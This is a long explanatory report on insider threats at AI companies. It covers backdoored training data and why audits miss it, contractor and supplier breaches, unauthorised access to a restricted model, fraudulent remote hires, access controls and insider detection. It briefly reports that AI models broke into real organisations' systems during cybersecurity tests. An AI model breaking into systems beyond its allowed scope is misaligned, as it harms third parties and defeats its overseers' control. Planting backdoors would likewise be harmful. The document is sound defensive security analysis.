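TrojAI deliberately focused on what a defender can learn from the finished model alone, which may be all a buyer has. An AI company investigating its own model also has the training data, logs, and copies saved earlier in the run. It should therefore have a better chance of finding a backdoor, though the programme did not set out to measure how much better.

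### Where the defences fail

Review by a colleague, ideally with a rule that a second person must approve each change, covers only the changes that people submit. Tian's former colleagues reproduce one change that they say he submitted to ByteDance's internal code system in March, where a reviewer could have questioned it. The altered code they found in July was on an individual machine, outside that process. Phantom Transfer suggests that even a well-informed reviewer can miss tampering with data.

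A company can also keep records, in storage that nobody can rewrite, of who changed which data and code and where each piece of data came from. Comparing a file's hash, a short string calculated from its contents, with one recorded earlier shows whether someone has altered the file. Like Google's upload logs in Ding's case, such records help mainly after someone becomes suspicious. ByteDance's login records quickly pointed to Tian, but only after a colleague had found the altered code. Such records also don't show intent, and an engineer whose job is to edit training data will appear in them constantly.

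Hashes are least useful during training, when the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare. Keeping a full record of each step would take an enormous amount of storage. Once training ends, a company can use hashes to check that the model it is running is the one it approved. Tian's former colleagues allege that he gave them PixArt, an open-source model, to test and presented it as his own project's model. Comparing the files with a saved copy from the training run would have caught such a switch.

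Repeating a training run could reveal interference with the machines, but large runs don't give exactly the same result twice even without interference, and a full repeat would cost about as much as the original. If someone altered the data, even a perfect repeat would reproduce the backdoor. Repeating a small part with fresh components is more practical. According to the former colleagues, LlamaGen's problem disappeared when its author downloaded a clean copy of a component from its public source, but nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

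Independent tests of the finished model should catch lost ability or a political slant, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless testers happen to use its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that examining the weights can often reveal backdoors that such tests miss, but TrojAI's findings on large language models don't support that much optimism. The testers also need their own copy of the tests, because an insider who can change the training code may be able to change the automated graders too.

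## Contractors, suppliers and applicants with false identities

Many people who don't work for an AI company need access to something it owns. Independent testers examine its models, freelancers label training data and rate a model's answers, agencies supply temporary engineers, and other companies store its files or measure how customers use its website. They are all insiders under CISA's definition. The AI company usually knows much less about them than about its own staff, because another company chooses, pays and checks them.

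### How access reaches a stranger

Suppose Mara's company wants outside testers to examine a new model. Access passes through three steps:

1. Mara's company signs a contract with a testing company, reviews its security and opens an account for it.
2. The testing company gives the work to its own staff or to freelancers, after whatever checks it normally makes. It may pass part of the work to another supplier.
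3. A freelancer named Jonas logs in from his own laptop at home.

Mara's company can see that someone is using the account, but it may never have heard of Jonas. If he leaves the testing company, his login keeps working until one of the two companies disables it, and each may expect the other to do so.

Individual freelancers can see sensitive material. Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to Smith (2025). Meta had hired the workers through two platforms, Alignerr and Outlier. Scale AI, a supplier to Meta, owns Outlier.

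Mistakes are also more likely where two companies share responsibility. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It ran the tests with Irregular, a security company that employs several of the people who wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a failure of operational security as well as the models' behaviour. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, so the connection might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer.

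### The Mixpanel breach

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their access to its API. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on November 8, 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the attackers used a text message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems.

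According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on November 9 that an attacker had exported customer data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on November 25 it shared the affected data. OpenAI informed the public the next day.

The data could include a user's name, email address, approximate location, browser, operating system and account or organisation ID. It included no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI first described the people affected as API users. In December it clarified that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users, including some who had sent requests to its help centre.

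Mixpanel hasn't said how many employees the messages deceived or what those employees gave away. But it replaced compromised credentials, ended all active sessions and reset every employee's password, so the attackers probably obtained at least one login. In the terms used earlier, someone at Mixpanel was a compromised insider with access to OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own passkeys and phishing training could not have protected that person's account.

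The stolen details are mainly useful for more phishing, as OpenAI warned its users. A false billing notice is more convincing if it quotes the right organisation ID. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would review its other suppliers and set stricter security requirements for them.

OpenAI could also have reduced the damage by sending less data. An analytics company can count visits and follow a user from page to page using a random number instead of a name and email address. That would have made some work harder, such as finding out which customer had a fault, but a thief would have learned much less.

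### Scale AI's open documents

Scale AI exposed its customers' material without being attacked. Business Insider found in 2025 that the company used public Google Docs to manage projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". Anyone with the link could open the files, some of which were labelled "confidential", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. They included private emails and confidential documents about training AI models.

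Public links are convenient for a supplier with a large, changing workforce because nobody has to create an account for each new contractor. But the supplier can't remove one person's access when a project ends, since the link still works.

Strangers could also edit some of the documents. By changing the instructions for a labelling project, they could have caused contractors to produce bad training data without needing access to the AI company's own systems. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Customers would have had difficulty spotting such a change because Scale AI held the documents and their edit histories.

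### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited number of companies. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day and were still using it regularly two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and on documents its reporters had seen.

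According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group that got in belongs to a Discord channel that hunts for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg's source had permission to use some Anthropic models and testing software through contract work for a company that evaluated them. The group then guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic used for its other models, which the breach at Mercor had revealed.

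The group used the running model, and nobody has reported that the group copied the weights. The source said members had tried harmless tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided questions about cybersecurity, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The source also said they could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. The source appears to be the contractor whose access made this possible, which is a reason for some caution about the claim of harmless intent.

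Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had accessed its Mythos model through a supplier's systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The company had found no evidence that the access went beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because the group could have used the model entirely through the supplier. But Anthropic's statement did not confirm how the group got in, so that detail depends on Bloomberg's source and documents.

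Tom's Hardware traces the incident through Mercor to the tampered LiteLLM package. That chain explains how the group could guess the model's location, but a correct guess should not have been enough to gain access. If the account is accurate, the system accepted the contractor's login for a model the contractor had no permission to use. Checking logins against a list of each model's permitted users would have stopped this even if the location had been public. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly criticises restricting a model through suppliers' environments instead of technical controls.

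David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across about 40 companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. The formula from the discussion of phishing supports this: if 2,000 people each have a 0.1 percent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have had access, but that is a guess, since this group had help from a contractor with a valid login.

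### Workers with borrowed identities

Some outsiders get access by applying for a job. North Korea's government earns money from IT workers abroad who take remote jobs at US companies in other people's names. A typical case has five steps:

1. A broker supplies an identity. Oleksandr Didenko, from Kyiv, sold stolen American identities to workers who got jobs at 40 US companies. A court sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.
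2. The worker applies for a job under that name. A helper in the United States may complete the identity forms, as Fortune (2025) reports that Christina Chapman did.
3. The employer sends a laptop to the helper's home. Investigators call a home with many such laptops a laptop farm.
4. The helper connects the laptop so that the worker can control it from abroad. The employer sees a login from an American home.
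5. The employer pays the helper or a shell company, which sends most of the money overseas.

Courts sentenced four American helpers in April and May 2026, and their three cases show the scale of the fraud. The figures come from two Justice Department press releases whose titles both begin *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced*, one about Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang and the other about Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince.

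| Helpers | Employers deceived | Money earned | Employers' other costs | Prison sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | At least $3 million | 9 years, and 7 years 8 months |
| Erick Prince | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | More than $1 million | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | More than $500,000 | 18 months |

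Employers in Knoot's case spent about twice as much on checking and repairing their systems as they had paid in wages. In Prince's case, employers paid less than $15,000 each on average, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. The US government has said that a single worker can earn up to $300,000 a year.

The schemes also harm the people whose names the workers use. Knoot received laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real person whose identity the group had stolen. Most or all of the wages were falsely reported to the tax authorities in that person's name.

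The schemes have continued despite repeated raids. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. In October 2026, it announced charges against 14 people, searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors allege that two of the accused, both Americans, helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies.

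*DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) links that money to the Texas homes. But the Justice Department didn't respond when asked whether the charges and raids were connected, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* (iTnews) reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived. The workers are mostly out of reach and can look for new helpers.

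### AI help, and hires at AI companies

An applicant can use a language model to write a CV, suggest answers during an interview and complete a coding test. Face-changing software can help the applicant resemble the photograph on a stolen document. Once hired, the applicant can use a model to write much of the code and polish messages to colleagues, which may let one worker hold several jobs. Google has seen North Korean recruiters use Gemini to research technical jobs and salaries, which is much the same information a false applicant needs.

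A good score on a coding test is therefore weaker evidence of an applicant's skill than it used to be, and it was never evidence of identity. AI use isn't a useful warning sign either, especially at a company whose own engineers write most of their code with AI.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a developer of large AI models hiring a North Korean worker. The closest documented case involves a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. According to the Justice Department's account of the Wang case, someone overseas used one of the contractor's laptops between January and April 2024 to take technical files, including some under US arms export controls.

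As with thefts of model weights, the absence of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because prosecutors usually don't name the employers and a worker who does the job competently might never attract suspicion.

### Wages, theft and extortion

A worker who wants a salary has good reason to do the job and avoid attention. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes the US Treasury's account of a North Korean manager in Russia whose task was to make sure workers met their earnings targets. In such a case, the employer mainly suffers the cost of the clean-up, but it has also unknowingly sent money to a sanctioned government.

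Other workers use the same access to steal. Cybersecurity Dive reported that charging documents from June 2025 described workers who sent their pay to the North Korean government and also stole sensitive information and cryptocurrency from employers. Some workers have also demanded money from companies whose data they held. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused North Korea's workers abroad of extorting "substantial payments".

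The court cases give totals for wages but don't show how often workers with false identities steal or extort. An employer can't safely assume that such a worker only wanted a salary, because a worker who has lost the job no longer needs the employer's goodwill. It makes sense to close the worker's account before telling them, and then to check what it was used to copy.

After a government's worker is hired at an AI company, the government may come to care more about the model weights or training code the worker is close to than about the salary.

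### Checks on suppliers

An AI company can require a separate login for each person at a supplier, with access to only one project. It could then see which tester was using its model and remove that person without locking out their colleagues. It can also have suppliers' staff work on remote desktops that it controls, where they can use files but not download them. Remote desktops wouldn't stop someone from photographing the screen, and they slow down work that needs special tools.

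A contract can require the supplier to name everyone with access, ask before subcontracting work, and report incidents within a fixed time. OpenAI waited 16 days for its copy of the Mixpanel data. A stricter deadline might have shortened the wait, although Mixpanel also needed time to work out what the attacker had taken. A contract can't prevent a breach, and a supplier's promise to check staff gives little assurance if the customer never asks for proof. Prince's company, for example, supplied employers with "certified" IT workers who he knew were using false identities.

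Access should also end on time. Logins are safest when each expires after a set period, such as 30 days, unless a manager at the AI company renews it. Forgotten accounts then close automatically, though an active contractor will occasionally be locked out mid-task.

### Checks on remote applicants

A stolen identity may pass an ordinary database check, because the name, address and work history can all belong to a real person. To confirm that the applicant is that person, the employer has to compare a live face with an identity document. This is most reliable in person, since edited documents and face-changing software may defeat a video call. The employer should repeat the comparison before the first login, because one person can pass the interview and another can collect the credentials. A passkey doesn't prevent this kind of fraud, because the employer would issue it to the false worker.

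Delivering the work laptop gives the employer another chance to check a worker's identity. The employer can hand it over at an office or at a collection point that requires photo identification, and can question a late change of delivery address. But each employer normally sees just one laptop going to an ordinary home. Kejia Wang's helpers hosted hundreds of computers, which no single employer would have noticed. Companies therefore have good reason to share information about suspicious addresses. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second among all AI security priorities, while vetting people with access to sensitive AI did not make their top ten.

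A company can block unapproved remote-control programs like those Knoot installed. Some helpers in the Wang case instead used KVM switches, which connect to a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse ports. The laptop may treat the switch as an ordinary keyboard and screen, so software that checks only for remote-control programs can miss it.

All these checks burden honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for remote jobs and ten of them use false identities. A check that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest applicants would flag about 50 honest people, more than five for each impostor it catches. Some of those honest people will have recently changed their names or moved house, and others will have had a poor internet connection during the call.

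In-person checks are also harder for applicants who live far from an office or who want remote work because of a disability. The employer can pay for the journey or arrange the check near the applicant's home. It can also reserve the strictest checks for jobs with access to valuable systems, but it should apply them to every applicant for those jobs. Singling out people with Korean names or foreign accents would be unfair, and would work poorly against impostors who have assumed American identities.

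## Limiting access and detecting misuse

Background checks help a company decide whom to let in, but some of the people it admits will misuse their access, and phishers will take over the accounts of others. A company can limit the harm by restricting what each person can do and by detecting misuse early.

### Least privilege and separate projects

Least privilege means giving each person only the access they need for their current task. Mara, for example, needs the code and the machines for her own training run. She doesn't need last year's models, the customer database or the power to delete logs, so a phisher who takes over her account shouldn't get them either.

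People tend to accumulate permissions. Someone who joins a project for a month may still have access to its files two years later. RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which included interviews with 32 experts, recommends tracking who has access to what and frequently removing permissions that people no longer need. Expiry dates work for employees' permissions as well as for contractors' logins. Anthropic (2026) lists controls of this kind that it planned in October 2024. An employee who needed the model weights would give a reason, confirm with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, then receive only the necessary permissions for a limited time.

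Compartmentalisation, or keeping projects apart, applies the same idea to knowledge. If Mara never learns a training method, she can't reveal it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting research secrets and identifies 44 ways an attacker could get at them. Controls on computers aren't enough, because a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give a secret away.

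Researchers learn from each other's failed experiments, so a team without access to those results may repeat the failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection, and the top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

Anthropic slightly narrowed access to its risk reports in July 2026. It had promised to share complete versions with all staff who hold its regular clearance. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with a few things removed. As a result, fewer people can leak the most sensitive details or notice a mistake in them.

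### Weights that staff can use but not copy

Most people who work with a model don't need the file that holds its weights. They need to send the model text and read its answers, or to train it further. A company can keep the weights on dedicated servers and let staff reach them only through software that does these jobs. RAND describes three ways to do it:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as sending text in and getting text out.
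- Researchers run any code they like on the server, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
- Researchers work freely on computers with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

The review in the first design has to be careful, because a function that reads one weight looks harmless, but someone could call it repeatedly until they had every weight. Many popular programs for debugging and for interpretability research (studying how a model works inside) give full access to the weights, so any of these designs would force some researchers to change their tools.

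The second design relies on a quota for how much data each researcher may take out. If the weights take up one terabyte and the quota is one gigabyte a month, as RAND suggests, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy the whole file. But a thief may not need the whole file. A rougher copy with only four bits per weight can still perform decently, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file.

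At 100 gigabytes, one researcher would need more than eight years to steal the model, which would be badly outdated by then. Fifty researchers who pooled their quotas would need two months, and fifty is RAND's example of a maximum number of accounts with a quota. The cap is therefore strong against one thief but much weaker against an attacker who controls many accounts.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. A cap also does little to protect secrets that take up little data. The thousand files that Linwei Ding took from Google might well have fitted within a limit of one gigabyte a month.

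In the longer term, companies may be able to rely on confidential computing. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, which holds the key and runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among all AI security priorities in 2026, so the work was presumably still far from finished.

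A developer cannot recall a leaked copy of a model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had been giving the model file itself to approved outside researchers.

### Two-person authorisation

Somebody occasionally has to copy the weights, for example to set up a new data centre. For such actions a company can require a second person's approval. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is malicious. If the company picks two employees at random, and one person's honesty has no connection with the other's, the chance that both are malicious is:

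1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Real requests rarely meet those conditions. A malicious employee chooses the moment and often the approver too. A more useful way to write the chance that a request is malicious and still goes through is p × q, where p is the chance that the person asking is malicious and q is the chance that the second person approves a malicious request for any reason at all. The figure of one in a million assumes that only another malicious person, met by coincidence, would ever approve. The other values of q in this table are invented, but not absurd:

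| Why the second person approves | q | Chance that a request is malicious and succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happens to be malicious too | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The first person has recruited them | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Approves without reading | 30% | About 1 in 3,300 |

Collusion is easier than it sounds because the second person doesn't have to know what is going on. RAND points out that a foreign intelligence service can hide who it is and what it wants, and fit its story to the employee's own views. For example, it might tell someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive that a file is going to a campaign for openness. A recruiter can also ask for a small, apparently harmless favour and then threaten to expose the employee for doing it. If a state has placed or recruited two people on one team, the calculation can no longer treat them as independent.

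Approving requests out of habit probably does more damage day to day. Someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a week soon stops reading them, like the developer approving a coding agent's commands. If a refusal has no consequences, the requester can ask someone else. If each colleague has a 5 percent chance of approving, someone who asks 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of success. Refusals should therefore be reported to the security team, and companies should reserve the rule for a few important actions so that approvers stay alert.

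An outsider who has phished two employees can make a request from one account and approve it from the other. To counter this, RAND's fourth security level includes a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that guards the weights. The delay prevents an attacker from making the change overnight and gives colleagues time to see the request. The approval rule also fails if someone can bypass it, such as with an override command or direct access to the underlying files.

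Even if a second approver misses 30 percent of malicious requests (q = 30 percent), they stop the other 70 percent. A second approver might also have questioned the employee who extended Microsoft's storage link by 30 years.

### The five security levels

RAND groups these controls, and many others, into five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes all the controls from the levels below.

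| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks for against insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Access by job role, a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Insiders are outside its scope, though it requires weights to stay on servers and a log of every sensitive action |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, two-person approval, background checks, an insider threat programme |
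| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, closer screening of people with direct access, occasional integrity tests |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, a completely isolated network for the weights |

Level 2 is mostly good ordinary practice, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Level 3 is much stricter. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code under a data cap, at most 50 work with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. People with access to the weights would be screened extensively every six months. The security team would have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the staff, whichever is larger, which is 250 people at a company of 5,000.

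Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They agreed even less about the top security levels. Some thought level 3 would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

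RAND's definition of level 3 includes disgruntled employees and industrial spies, but it is less clear where an employee who works for a capable intelligence service belongs. She has that service's money, advice and tools, so a company that wants to stop her presumably needs much of level 4 or 5. RAND doesn't offer the levels as a formal standard, and a company that says it has reached level 3 could reasonably mean several different things.

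### What the companies promise

Of the AI companies, Anthropic has said most clearly in public which insiders it tries to stop and which it doesn't. Its current protections, called ASL-3, took effect in May 2025 and include caps on outgoing data and two-person authorisation. Anthropic says the security measures are meant to protect against attackers other than states. That same month, it changed the standard so that it doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders" or insiders working for a state.

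Anthropic used the term for anyone who has access to systems that process the model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer whose job let her request that access would be out of scope, even if she acted alone and out of greed.

Anthropic has given two reasons for not protecting against these insiders, and both could be true. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it argues that the protection wasn't warranted, because few employees could steal a model and the danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. The second reason is less reassuring. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic says that stopping these insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

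The July 2026 policy recommends much stricter protections for future AI. Once AI can replace a company's whole research staff, or dramatically speeds up AI progress, Anthropic recommends that developers show the AI wouldn't make a catastrophe much easier to cause, even for malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Under the earlier policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

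OpenAI's public statements are broader and vaguer. The company says it uses access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, but not how strong they are. Delaney and colleagues quote its *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, as requiring safeguards that withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". That wording excludes no insiders, but it doesn't specify how capable an insider the safeguards must stop.

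In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* that a new version of the framework was still to come in August.

Delaney and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025. The passage they quote is about AI models that might undermine human control inside the company, not about dishonest staff. They also note that in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies accepted safety commitments that recognise insider threats.

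Anthropic looks worst in this comparison mainly because it has said what it can't do. A company whose policy excludes nobody may be no better protected, and outsiders can't check.

California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, but they set no minimum for what the plan contains. The EU's code of practice specifically requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May serves as its official plan in California and as its public summary under the EU code.

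### How a company detects misuse

Since access limits can't stop everyone, companies also look for signs of misuse. It usually goes like this:

1. Systems log who opened, copied or changed what, and when, in storage that ordinary staff can't edit.
2. Software works out a baseline of normal behaviour for each person or team, such as Mara's usual hours, files and amounts of data.
3. The software raises an alert when someone departs from the baseline, for example with a first large upload to a personal account.
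4. A human investigator looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new project, and decides whether to go further.

A patient thief can defeat the baseline. If Mara copied ten extra files a day from her first week, the software would treat this as normal for her. An honest colleague who changes teams could trigger a false alarm by opening hundreds of unfamiliar files.

The logs are also useless if nobody reads them, as Google found with Ding. A control can stop working without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The affected conversations were with contractors and numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

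The Next Web also describes a case of misuse on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, alerted the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the incident within 90 minutes. This may be the episode that Bloomberg reported that month.

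A company can get clearer alerts by planting decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has any reason to open, so almost any access deserves investigation. Anthropic has planned to use fake weights, though RAND notes that many experts think decoys don't work. An insider who knows where the real weights are doesn't need to open the fake ones.

Companies can also monitor employees who may be about to leave. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk), a law firm's advice to AI companies, recommends closer monitoring of valuable employees who sell shares, go to interviews or hint that they will resign. It also recommends checking the logs and requiring a sworn statement when someone leaves. The timing makes sense, since xAI accuses Xuechen Li of copying files three days before he resigned. But plenty of honest people sell shares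 and go to interviews, and Ding signed a false statement that he had deleted his files. Of these measures, only the log check doesn't depend on the employee's honesty.

Colleagues notice things that logs don't record. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. The figure doesn't show how many honest employees also worried their colleagues.

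### Why most flagged employees are innocent

Malicious employees are rare, so even a very good detector will mostly flag honest ones. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are malicious. A detector catches 90 percent of malicious employees and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

- Malicious employees flagged: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- Honest employees flagged: 0.01 × 4,995 = about 50

The detector flags about 54 people, of whom 4 or 5 are malicious. A flagged employee therefore has roughly a one in twelve chance of being malicious, even though the detector correctly clears 99 percent of honest staff. A manager who hears only that the detector is "99 percent accurate" might easily fire 50 innocent people.

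For half of the flagged employees to be guilty, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent. That would be very hard, because honest people often change projects, work late before a deadline or download a lot of data before a flight.

Running the detector repeatedly makes the problem worse. If it runs every month and each month's false alarms fall on people at random, about 570 honest employees would come under suspicion at least once in a year. In reality, the same unusual people would probably set it off repeatedly, so fewer would be affected, but the experience would be more unpleasant for them.

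A second, independent check helps a great deal. Suppose investigators clear 90 percent of the honest people on the list and keep 90 percent of the guilty. About 5 honest and 4 guilty people would remain. But the investigators need new evidence, such as a project record that explains the downloads. If they only reread the same log entry, they are likely to repeat the software's mistake.

Limiting access also makes false alarms easier to handle. If only 100 employees can reach the weights, a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate wrongly flags about one of them. The odds that a flagged person is guilty stay the same, but a company has time to investigate one person properly and discreetly.

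The company's response to an alert should reflect these odds. At one in twelve, it makes sense to preserve the logs and quietly ask what project the person is on. Pausing an unusually large transfer is also reasonable, because a wrong guess delays an honest employee by only an hour or so, but an accusation needs much better evidence.

### AI-based detection and synthetic data

AI could improve both the alert and the investigation. A language model can check the project record, the code change and the log entry together, which may show that Mara downloaded the files because her manager had asked her to. In an effort it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

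It is hard to know how well such systems work. Companies don't publish their employees' logs, for privacy reasons, and they have few confirmed cases to learn from. Researchers therefore often test detectors on synthetic data, particularly data sets from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group. A program simulates a company, generates its employees' logins, emails and file copies, and adds a few malicious employees who follow a written scenario.

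A detector can do well on synthetic data by learning patterns produced by the program that generated it. The simulated honest employees probably behave more regularly than real ones, who fall ill, swap shifts and help other teams, and the simulated thieves roughly follow the scenario author's idea of how thieves behave. If a detector's false alarm rate rises from 1 percent in the test to 3 percent in a real company, it will flag about 150 honest employees instead of 50, and the chance that a flagged person is guilty will fall to about 3 percent.

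Accuracy, the usual score, can also mislead. In the company of 5,000, a program that never flags anyone is right about 4,995 people, so it is 99.9 percent accurate. Delaney and colleagues ask companies that use AI to monitor other AI systems for two more useful figures, the share of known bad behaviour that the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. The same two figures would let a company do the base-rate calculation for its staff.

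A better test is to hire people to act as insiders on the real system. At level 3, RAND recommends giving an outside team employee credentials and letting it try to steal the weights. Everyone else's logs are real, and so are the false alarms. But these exercises are expensive, so companies won't run many. In five exercises, a detector that catches only 55 percent of thieves would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all five.

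### The dispute over vetting

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a meeting room, started a new argument about whom AI companies should hire. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) collects extracts from the press coverage. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, again argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft".

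There is a reasonable case for some stricter checks. An ordinary background check covers criminal records and previous jobs, but would probably reveal little about debts, secret second jobs or pressure on relatives abroad. At level 4, RAND recommends that people with direct access to the weights go through a programme matching the one the US government uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. Amy Zegart, a Stanford professor who studies intelligence, called Silicon Valley "ground zero for espionage" and expected more cases. An anonymous former CIA official told CNBC that the OpenAI case was probably "the tip of the iceberg", but gave no evidence that others could check.

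Vetting also has a poor record against the best spies. RAND's examples of recruited insiders include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI. Both worked for agencies that vet their staff far more thoroughly than any AI company could. A check before hiring also can't detect someone whom a foreign service approaches after they are hired.

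Checks modelled on security clearances raise the question of whether to exclude foreign nationals, because the US government generally gives clearances only to citizens. Suppose, pessimistically, that half of the 5,000 employees are foreign nationals and that they include four of the five malicious ones. Excluding all foreign nationals would remove four malicious people and 2,496 honest ones, and the fifth malicious employee might attract less suspicion afterwards. Foreign intelligence services would also have more reason to recruit citizens. US law, with good reason, generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin.

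The loss of talent could be severe. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. She called foreign employees a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship. OpenAI has an obvious interest in hiring whom it likes, but a US company that turned these researchers away could hardly stop them from joining rivals abroad. After the arrest, OpenAI employees discussed whether the Trump administration might press the company not to hire foreign nationals.

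Vetting also slows research, since a thorough investigation can take months and a project may not be able to wait that long. RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights, because this deters theft. But an employee who feels constantly watched may be slower to admit that she typed her password into a fake page. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger at an AI company.

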